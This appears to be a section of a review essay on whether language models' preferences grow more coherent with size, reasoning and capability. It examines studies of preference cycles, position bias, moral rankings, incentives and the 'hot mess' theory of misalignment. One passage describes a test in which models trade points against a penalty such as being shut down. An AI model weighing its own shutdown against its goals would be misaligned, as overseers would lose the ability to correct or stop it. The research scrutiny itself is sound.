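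Coherence rises with size in both modes on the direct comparisons. A ladder with all 42 answers in order contains no cycle, and the model's answers to it don't depend on which option comes first. This measure is closer than strict monotonicity to what Mazeika and colleagues meant by coherence, but it is also an easier test, since a model only has to recognise which of two similar outcomes is better. Because GPT-5.5 helped to select the ladders, they may also suit GPT-5.4 Standard better than the smaller models. Still, the effect of size across the same three models reverses depending on the measure.

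Three models from one developer are weak evidence for a general claim. The researchers deny a link with capability because of comparisons between individual models, but they did not correlate strict monotonicity with a benchmark score across their ten models. Coherence could also rise steeply among very weak models, such as the smallest ones that Mazeika and colleagues tested, and level off among stronger ones. A study that includes few weak models would miss that rise.

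Reasoning has a clearer effect than size. It adds 33 points to Nano's score for strict monotonicity, 20 to Mini's and 17 to Standard's, so that Nano with reasoning beats Standard without it. Outside this family, the effect is smaller or negative. Reasoning raises Claude Opus 4.6's score from 76.0% to 80.1% and Nemotron 3 Super's from 71.9% to 74.0%, but lowers GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. The researchers allowed GPT-5.4 only 150 to 200 tokens of output with reasoning on, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models, which may have cut some answers short.

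A model has the same weights whether its reasoning is on or off, so the gain in the GPT-5.4 family arises while the model is answering, although training gave it the ability to reason. Many comparisons in *AI Revealed Preferences* are between an older model without reasoning and a newer model with it, and these mix this gain with the effects of other changes between the models.

### Investments and moral violations

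Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For example, one option had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another had 12% and 20%. The models answered without reasoning first. For seven open models, the researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from the models' internal scores, so they did not need to repeat any question.

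Preference cycles were rare. Buchanan and Foster took sets of three investments in which a model preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether it also preferred A to C. Random choices would pass this check half the time. Their text gives pass rates of 0.957 to 1.000, but their table also lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which is a cycle in about one in seven sets. Investments are easy to rank consistently because a model can use a simple formula that weighs return against risk. High scores here are therefore weak evidence of how well a model compares very different outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in poverty.

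The models did much worse when offered a third option. Suppose a model is twice as likely to choose investment A as investment B. Adding investment C, which has a lower return and a higher risk than both, should not change that ratio. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. On Buchanan and Foster's index, 1 means the ratio stays the same and 0.5 means it changes threefold. The models' averages range from 0.122 (about a fifteenfold change) for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

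Their sample includes three pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same developer and series, so we can examine the effect of size within each pair.

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |

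Transitivity rises slightly with size or is already perfect, while independence falls in every pair. Part of the fall may come from the index itself. The larger Llama and Qwen models react more strongly to a given difference between two investments, and the same relative disturbance shifts the ratio further when preferences are stronger. This cannot explain the fall in the GPT-4o pair, where Buchanan and Foster estimate a slightly weaker reaction for the larger model. They interpret the results as showing that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. A test that only checks for cycles would not detect this instability.

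In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models on moral judgments, where no formula helps. They showed each model pairs of short scenarios, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The model had to pick the morally worse one. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of scenarios, from the most to the least severe, and presented each set in two orders, which makes 60 sets of choices across the five models.

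In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ordering of the seven principles. This was true of only 8 sets when every choice also needed a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting an ordering and 6 also meeting the 90% requirement. DeepSeek V3.2 had 9 of 12 sets that fitted an ordering, but none met the 90% requirement.

A rate of 36 out of 60 shows that the models' choices are much more structured than coin tosses. One cycle among the 35 possible sets of three principles is enough to rule out an ordering, so if a model decided all 21 pairs by coin toss, its choices would fit an ordering only about once in 400 attempts.

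But position bias can also produce structure. A model that always picks the first scenario will look perfectly transitive if the principles appear in the same order in every pair, and its ranking will reverse if the researchers reverse that order. Something like this may have happened in Wasson and colleagues' tests. When they swapped the two scenarios, the ranking or the set of violations changed in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of these, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed.

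When Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have clear moral rankings that were very similar to one another. For three of these four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. They warn that any study that averages over presentation orders before testing for consistency may find a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets of answers.

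Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so this warning applies to them. The averaging removes position bias, but it could also make a model look more orderly than its answers to individual questions are. In its results for questions, *AI Revealed Preferences* counted cycles without that averaging and still found fewer of them in more capable models.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), tested trade-offs that only an AI system would face. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, a model plays for points in a game but faces a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. They tested eight models on several kinds of trade-off, and the size of the stakes had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of 48 cases. A model that ignores the stakes could answer every question the same way and never form a cycle, so this result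 is evidence about sensitivity to penalties more than about transitivity.

### Size, capability or neither?

The studies that find a rise and those that find none mostly measure different things. In two large samples, one of stated preferences and one of revealed preferences, cycles are rarer in more capable models. The evidence on model size comes from only a few model families, and whether coherence rises with size in those families depends on the measure. None of the 2026 studies above tested a model released since mid-2026, so it is still unknown whether the pattern holds for the latest models.

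| Measure | Models | Does coherence rise with size? | Does it rise with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles among stated preferences (Mazeika and colleagues) | 23 chat models | Not reported separately | Yes |
| Cycles in choices between questions (*AI Revealed Preferences*) | 20 models | Not tested | Yes, and equally with release date |
| Cycles in choices between work tasks (*AI Revealed Preferences*) | 20 models | Not tested | No clear rise without the models that have a strong position bias |
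| Direct comparisons within a ladder (*Incoherent Values?*) | Three sizes of GPT-5.4 | Yes | Not tested |
| Strict monotonicity (*Incoherent Values?*) | Ten models, including three sizes of GPT-5.4 | No, Mini scores highest | No clear link, but no correlation reported |
| Transitivity between investments (Buchanan and Foster) | Three pairs out of 12 models | Slightly, or already perfect | Not tested |
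| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (Buchanan and Foster) | Three pairs out of 12 models | No, it falls | Not tested |
| A single ordering of moral principles (Wasson and colleagues) | Five models | Not tested | Not tested |

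## Could fewer contradictions simply mean less random answering?

More capable models show fewer preference cycles, at least in the stated preferences that Mazeika and colleagues collected and in the choices between questions in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Weak models may have less orderly preferences than strong ones, or they may order outcomes the same way but follow that ordering less reliably.

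### One ordering, followed more or less reliably

Suppose a model ranks a kayak above a mug and the mug above a pencil. In each pair, it picks the higher-ranked outcome with probability p, independently of its other answers. Its three answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- It picks the kayak over the mug and the mug over the pencil, but the pencil over the kayak. Two answers follow the ordering and one goes against it, which has probability p²(1 − p).
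- It picks the mug over the kayak and the pencil over the mug, but the kayak over the pencil. One answer follows the ordering and two go against it, which has probability p(1 − p)².

The chance of a cycle is the sum of these:

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)[p + (1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options and, in each pairwise comparison, independently picks the higher-ranked one with probability p. At p = 0.5 its answers are random, and the chance of a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) is 25%. That chance falls to 9% at p = 0.9 and to about 1% at p = 0.99. Cycles can therefore almost vanish just because the answers become steadier, with no change in the ranking.

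The contradictions vanish even sooner if researchers ask each question many times and count only the majority answer. The last column of the table assumes 20 independent answers per pair, with ties settled by coin toss.

| Chance of picking the higher-ranked outcome | Cycles among single answers | Cycles among majorities of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% | 15% |
| 70% | 21% | 3% |
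| 80% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 9% | below 0.001% |

Steadier answers also improve the other two measures in Mazeika and colleagues' study. Decisiveness rises by definition. Held-out accuracy rises because the lower-ranked outcome gets a majority less often. At p = 0.6 this happens in about 19% of pairs, so even utilities that captured the ordering perfectly would predict only about 81% of the majorities. Steadier answers alone can therefore raise all three measures, which makes the agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks.

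### What steadier answers cannot explain

Less random answering removes cycles only if the model's underlying preferences form an ordering. Suppose a model tends to pick the kayak over the mug, the mug over the pencil and the pencil over the kayak, each with probability p. Its answers form a cycle if all three follow this tendency or all three go against it, which has probability p³ + (1 − p)³. This probability rises from 25% at p = 0.5 to 73% at p = 0.9 and 97% at p = 0.99, so this model produces more cycles as its answers become less random.

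A model could also choose arbitrarily within each pair and then give the same answer every time. Its decisiveness would be 100%, but about 25% of its sets of three options would still form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues similarly write that high decisiveness alone could come from "merely random arrangements". GPT-4o has a decisiveness of 90.3% and a cycle probability of about 2.5%, so most of its preferences must fit an ordering.

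The finding about strong models therefore still holds, but it doesn't show that weak models have no ordering. Preference coherence is a property of a model's choices, so steadier answers do make a model more coherent. But if steadiness is all that changes, we only need to explain why larger or newer models answer more reliably, which is much easier than explaining how an ordering of outcomes arose.

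Whether less random answering could explain the whole trend depends partly on how Mazeika and colleagues count cycles. They write that they randomly sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle. They refer readers to an appendix for the procedure, but that appendix covers robustness checks and doesn't describe the count. So we can't tell whether they used majorities or the frequencies of individual answers, or how they handled ties.

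If GPT-4o picked its favourite 90.3% of the time in every pair, about 8.8% of sets of three options would form a cycle when counted from single answers, and almost none would when counted from majority answers. The reported 2.5% lies in between. But GPT-4o's reliability surely varies, with near-unanimous answers on most pairs and an even split on a few. A model that followed a single ranking this unevenly could produce 2.5% under either way of counting.

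The researchers also asked mostly about pairs of outcomes with close estimated utilities, where answers are least steady. If the sampled sets of three came only from pairs the model had answered, they would contain more cycles than sets drawn from all 500 outcomes.

A better check would be to simulate answers from each model's fitted utilities and see whether the real answers contain more cycles than the simulated ones. If only weak models' real answers contained more cycles, less random answering could not fully explain the drop in contradictions. Mazeika and colleagues do not report this comparison.

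### When position decides the answer

A model that always picks "A" will show a 50:50 split when researchers pool its answers from both orderings of the options, just as a model answering at random would. Critics of the study pointed to questions where the model chose by position, which makes it doubtful that it had any preference between the outcomes. The researchers reply that choosing by position is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick an option.

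They support this by looking at pairs without a clear favourite. In a random sample of five such pairs per model, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They also fitted utilities with and without pooling the two orders, and pooling gave much better held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

But pooling answers from both orders should improve the fit whatever makes the answers depend on order. If a model picks "A" out of habit, asking in only one order makes it look as if the model always prefers whichever outcome came first. Pooling turns this into a tie, which utilities can fit easily. The better fit is a good reason to pool, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

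GPT-4o's choices between money and a car are stronger evidence. The order of the options decided its answer at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000, so order mattered only when the options were fairly close in value. However, the amounts at which order mattered could span almost a tenfold range, and we would expect real indifference to span a narrower one.

We can describe position bias as a bonus that the model adds to the utility of the option in its favoured position. If the utilities of two outcomes differ by more than the bonus, the model picks the one with higher utility in both orders. If they differ by less, it picks whichever outcome is in the favoured position, and pooling the two orders gives a tie. These ties are close to real indifference when the bonus is small, but when it is large they include pairs in which one outcome has much higher utility than the other.

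The researchers' reply is therefore plausible for GPT-4o but much less secure for small models. They write that order effects "grow rare in larger models". Suppose a small and a large model rank outcomes identically, but position decides 60% of the small model's pairs and 10% of the large one's, and both always pick the higher-ranked outcome in the remaining pairs. After pooling the two presentation orders, the small model's decisiveness is 70% and the large one's is 95%.

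The same data could show a steep fall in cycles or no change, depending on how ties are treated. If a coin toss settles them, and the tied pairs are scattered at random, the small model picks the higher-ranked outcome in 70% of pairs and the large one in 95%. The formula p(1 − p) then gives cycles in 21% of the small model's sets of three and about 5% of the large one's. If ties count as indifference, neither model has any cycles.

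Pooling also hides why a small model scores badly. A model that always answers "A" is predictable, yet its pooled decisiveness is exactly 50%, lower than the 58.7% for random answers. To test whether such a model is indifferent, researchers could let it answer "no preference" and see whether it does so on the pairs where its choice had depended on position. They could also report how often each model's answer changes when the options are swapped, which would show how much of the rise in decisiveness comes from weaker position bias.

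The task-choice experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* showed that position bias can account for much of a trend in preference cycles, so this concern has empirical support.

### Could a model follow several orderings?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared language models' real answers with simulated answers from a single ordering. They tested seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars.

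The researchers asked about all 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty items. They presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. They also labelled the options with random letters, so that a bias toward "A" could not favour any item.

The test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if it picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 60%, it must pick x over z at least 70% of the time. The idea is that x is further ahead of z than of y, so it should win at least as reliably. This is stricter than requiring no cycles. If the model picked x over z only 55% of the time, there would be no cycle, but the condition would fail.

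Any finite set of answers will contain some violations of the condition by chance. Chawla and colleagues therefore ordered the items by average win rate and estimated how the chance of winning rises with the gap between two items' averages. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this single ordering. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real answers violated the condition significantly more than the simulated ones. When they analysed each wording and each order separately, the excess remained in all 27 combinations they list.

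However, analysing the orders separately doesn't remove position bias, and can create cycles. In each half of the data, the item with the lower list number is always in the same position. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the lower-numbered item always comes first, which adds 1 to its score. Item 1 then beats item 2 (1 to 0.6), item 2 beats item 3 (1.6 to 1.2), and item 3 beats item 1 (1.2 to 1), so the answers form a cycle even though the model's utilities give a clear ordering.

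When we pool the two orders, a position bonus no longer causes violations, because an option's chance of winning still rises with its utility advantage. The failures in the pooled data are therefore better evidence against a simple position effect, although those data also mix the four wordings.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may follow several orderings, each of them consistent. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a model uses one of these three orderings for each answer, with equal probability:

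- kayak, mug, pencil
- mug, pencil, kayak
- pencil, kayak, mug

The kayak ranks above the mug in two of the three orderings, the mug above the pencil in two, and the pencil above the kayak in two. The model will therefore give each of these preferences about 67% of the time. Its majority preferences form a cycle even though every answer follows a consistent ordering.

The researchers looked for such orderings by fitting a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each ordering has a weight, the probability that the language model uses it for a given answer, and a separate probability that the language model picks at random instead of following it. The *effective number of orderings*, calculated from the weights, is 2 if two orderings have equal weight but about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%.

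More orderings always allow a closer fit, so the researchers also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to them. In most combinations, the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model. It improved predictions most on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all on city populations and jokes.

The table lists the models from smallest to largest. An asterisk marks estimates that did not settle properly during fitting.

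| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

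The effective number shows no simple trend with size. From Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 4 31B, it falls from 1.93 to 1.00 on moral dilemmas but rises from 1.00 to 3.12 on jokes. Across all seven models, its rank correlation with size is 0.16 for moral dilemmas, −0.22 for jokes, 0.24 for half-lives and −0.49 for populations. None of these is statistically significant, since seven models would require a correlation of about 0.79 in either direction. The figures for jokes are also less reliable than the others because the extra orderings barely improve prediction there.

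A model can have few effective orderings and still answer inconsistently. OLMo 3 7B has only one effective ordering on half-lives, but it has the largest excess of violations on that task. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with too little knowledge may fall back on a single uninformative ordering.

The measures disagree in the same way for the two Gemma models. Gemma 4 31B has a smaller excess than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, so the larger model is more coherent when judged by the size of the violations. This includes jokes, where it needs three orderings and Gemma 3 12B needs only one. But these figures come from the analysis that separated the two orders, so a weaker position bias could explain part of the improvement.

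### How far does the test reach?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the answers. They write that Thurstonian models, including the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true if every outcome's utility has the same variance. But the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the condition.

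Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Their standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 4, so the utility of z varies far more than the others. The Thurstonian formula gives:

- P(x over y) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(7.07), or almost 100%
- P(y over z) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 4²)) = Φ(0.25), or about 60%
- P(x over z) = Φ(2/√(0.1² + 4²)) = Φ(0.50), or about 69%

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be almost 100%, and it falls short by about 31 percentage points. Yet the items rank x, y, z by mean, from highest to lowest, and all three majorities agree with that ordering. The test therefore rules out a single ordering with equally noisy items, but the model could still have a single ordering and be much less certain about some items than others.

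The mixture results suggest the same thing. In eight of the 28 combinations in the table, the effective number of orderings is 1.00, and all eight fail the test. Gemma 4 31B fails it on moral dilemmas, even though the researchers describe its choices there with one ordering. They also did not compare their mixture's predictions with those of a Thurstonian model with separate variances, which could account for some of the same irregularities.

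One of the paper's examples can be explained without a second ordering. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, with weights of 29% and 12%, but 41st in the ordering with the most weight. According to the main text, 13.8% of the sets of three that include Denver violate the condition, compared with 5.7% on average. (An appendix gives this model's overall rate as 42%, without explaining the difference.) Denver could be like z above, a city whose size the model is very unsure of. Louisville is a similar case for Qwen 2.5 14B and allows the same explanation.

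An example from GPT-OSS 20B is harder to attribute to random answering. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These majority choices form a cycle, which a Thurstonian model never predicts, even with unequal variances. Unless the majorities are due to sampling error, no single ordering fits all three choices.

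How much this cycle matters depends on how common such cycles are. Fifty items make 19,600 sets of three, and the researchers picked this one as an illustration. They measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity but do not report the share of sets whose majorities form a cycle, so we can't compare their models with Mazeika and colleagues' on that share. They also acknowledge that they cannot use their data to distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across items.

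### Do weak and strong models share an ordering?

If weak models had the same ordering as strong models and merely followed it less reliably, their fitted utilities should still be similar, because random errors average out over many answers. Mazeika and colleagues collected roughly 700 answers per outcome (about 36 pairs on average, with 20 answers per pair). Yet they found that models' utilities became more similar to one another as MMLU scores rose, which suggests that the ordering itself changes, and not only how reliably models follow it.

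Position bias leaves some doubt about this. If a weak model chooses by position in almost every pair, pooling the two orders gives ties almost everywhere, and the fitted utilities will be mostly noise. They would then look unlike any other model's, even if the weak model had the same preference ordering as the others and a different format would bring it out.

On moral dilemmas, the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B correlate at only 0.06. Gemma 4 31B tends to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. Gemma 3 12B shows no such pattern, and in one of its two main orderings it spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

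Each person appeared in 49 pairs, and the researchers asked about every pair under eight combinations of wording and order, so random answering can hardly explain such a low correlation. Gemma 4 31B ranks the people differently from Gemma 3 12B, rather than just answering more consistently. But it is newer as well as larger, so the difference could come from its size, its training data or its post-training.

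## Do consistent answers about preferences carry over into behaviour?

Selection across generations depends on which models developers build on, and they choose based on how the models behave, such as whether their code runs and whether customers keep using them. Similarly, a rival can exploit a contradiction in a model's preferences only if the model acts on it, just as the trader in a money pump profits only when Croft pays for the swaps. If a model's preferences are coherent only in its answers to a questionnaire, competition does not select for that coherence directly, though coherent answers could still spread as a side effect.

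### Naming a favourite

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they had fitted to forced choices also predict answers to open-ended questions. For example, they asked which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The *utility-maximisation score* is the share of questions on which the model names the option with the highest fitted utility. It rises with MMLU accuracy and exceeds 60% for the largest models.

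With ten options, random naming would score 10%, so 60% would be far above chance, though in up to 40% of cases the model would still name an option that its own forced choices rank lower. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the two sets of answers could also agree because they have a common source. For example, a model may pick a famous painting in both formats because its training data contained much more text about that painting than about the others.

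Naming a favourite probably doesn't count as behaviour, because the model only says what it would do and its answer affects no real painting. The test therefore compares two kinds of stated preference. It does show that the ranking is not just a product of the "A" or "B" format, since here the model has to come up with the option itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* went further by having models carry out the tasks they chose, but the models were still choosing on request. Neither study shows whether preferences affect a model's work when the task is already fixed.

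### Offering models what they prefer

People often work harder for a reward they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's forced choices in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. In the first three domains, each outcome is a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of one religion. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9%, so the models' stated preferences were highly coherent on this measure.

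Model size seemed to matter little. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 93.6%, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. However, many of these outcomes are easy to rank because saving more lives of the same kind is obviously better, and the fitted utilities followed that rule almost perfectly. The policies can't be ranked by that rule, and on them Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek V3.2 tied for the lowest score, 88.9%.

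The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and English translations of Chinese passages. Zhou and Ackerman presented each task as a competition and told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a given outcome. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third of the same domain.

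Three other language models judged which text in each pair was better, without seeing the prizes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority verdict counted. There were 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain. More than half ended in a tie, and the results below exclude these.

Finding no difference would mean little if the models could not vary the quality of their writing, or if the judges could not detect the variation. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons with the same tasks, in which they urged the model to make its best effort, called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", or offered a harmful prize instead of none.

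| First text | Second text | Wins for the first text (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Less preferred prize | 51.2% (48.7–53.6%) |
| Urged to make an effort | Not urged | 76.8% (71.8–81.8%) |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7%) |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% (35.7–45.3%) |

Preferred prizes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to make an effort helped in 25. The top of the range for preferred prizes, 53.6%, is 3.6 points above an even split. Urging added 26.8 points, so any average effect of the prizes is probably less than a seventh as large.

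Prizes further apart in utility did not produce a reliably larger difference in essay quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better essays than a competition with no prize. These results make it less likely that the prizes were too similar, with models working equally hard to save one person or a thousand because both are good outcomes. Allowing the models to reason before writing made no difference either.

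The instructions may also have weakened the effect. The essay prompt, for instance, included an instruction not to mention the prize and to focus solely on the topic, which could have led the model to disregard the prize. This can't be the whole explanation, since harmful prizes made the texts worse even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

That result also limits the conclusion, because Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid and did not measure each model's utility for them. Strong aversions may therefore affect a model's work even though the milder preferences in its ranking do not. The researchers also note that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models.

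Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their experiment supports this well for the quality of a model's work, but preferences may matter more when the work itself involves a decision. According to their summary, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A developer comparing models by the quality of their code or essays would then see little trace of their preferences, but might see more by looking at their advice.

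### How large is the gap between stated and revealed preferences?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten wordings and counted how often the model favoured a given principle. They then gave the model concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that can avoid five pedestrians by swerving into someone else, and counted how often its choice followed the same principle.

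The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a gap of 37 points, a model that endorsed a principle in all ten wordings would follow it in 63% of the concrete cases. The gap varied greatly by subject. For GPT-4.1, it averaged 20 points on questions about equality and fairness and 62 on questions about returning favours or harm.

These figures probably overstate how often the models contradict themselves. In one version of the car scenario, saving the five pedestrians kills two people instead of one, and someone could consistently accept killing one person to save five but not killing two. In another test, the model answers whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, then chooses a partner while playing a character. The first answer is a belief about people, so a different choice in character doesn't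 contradict it. The supposedly revealed preferences are also answers to multiple-choice questions.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied decisions closer to those a model might make in practice. They gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From many cases, they estimated how much weight each model's decisions gave to avoiding a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral.

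Suppose missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the model must either diagnose the disease or rule it out. At a probability of 20%, ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and diagnosing it has the same expected loss, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A model with these preferences should therefore diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 20%. If the model's stated answer is that the two errors are equally bad, but it starts to diagnose at 20% instead of 50%, its stated and revealed preferences differ.

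Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying in infants. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with a single set of costs. None of the models described those costs accurately, and they had trouble adopting different ones when the researchers specified them.

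The researchers report that revealed preferences describe the models' actions substantially better than stated ones. Some advantage is expected because they fitted the revealed costs to the models' decisions. Still, a model can evidently act in a fairly orderly way but explain its decisions poorly. A questionnaire could therefore miss coherence in behaviour, which competition can reward, or find coherence in answers that has no effect on behaviour.

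### Are the errors of capable models consistent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that entities behave less coherently as they become smarter. He asked one group of people to rank animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

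The survey is weak evidence because it measured opinions instead of behaviour and because, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein sent it to his friends. The respondents may also have confused coherence with having a simple goal. A thermostat has one simple goal and Google has many complicated ones, but that does not mean Google's goals conflict.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

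error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct.

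The researchers call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. Over a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 for the model that always answers 12 and 1 for the model that alternates between 8 and 12. A third model answers 10 half the time and 14 half the time. Its average answer is 12, and its squared bias and variance are both 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

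For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues apply a version of this formula to the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Bias is then a steady preference for a wrong option, and variance is the tendency to favour different options on different attempts.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting they examined, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

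Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

The researchers also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error.

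### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objects to calling this quantity "incoherence", because a model that almost never fails could count as highly incoherent if nearly all of its error were variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that none of this supports predictions about superintelligent systems.

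In a reply to RobertM's post, Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word had caused confusion and that parts of their accompanying blog post overstated the implications. A later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and calls the effect of longer tasks the most robust finding.

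The team stood by its claim about size, replying that error-incoherence rises with intelligence in two of three main settings and shows a mixed pattern in the third. But the clear rises came from the survey and the small models trained on the imitation task. The mixed pattern came from Qwen3, the only one of the three settings in which the team tested actual language models of different sizes. So RobertM is right that there is little evidence for a general rise with size.

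*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) challenges the finding about length. In a multiple-choice question, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions rather than the models. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The correlation would remain, but it would not show that long reasoning makes a model less coherent in general.

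### How both findings can be true

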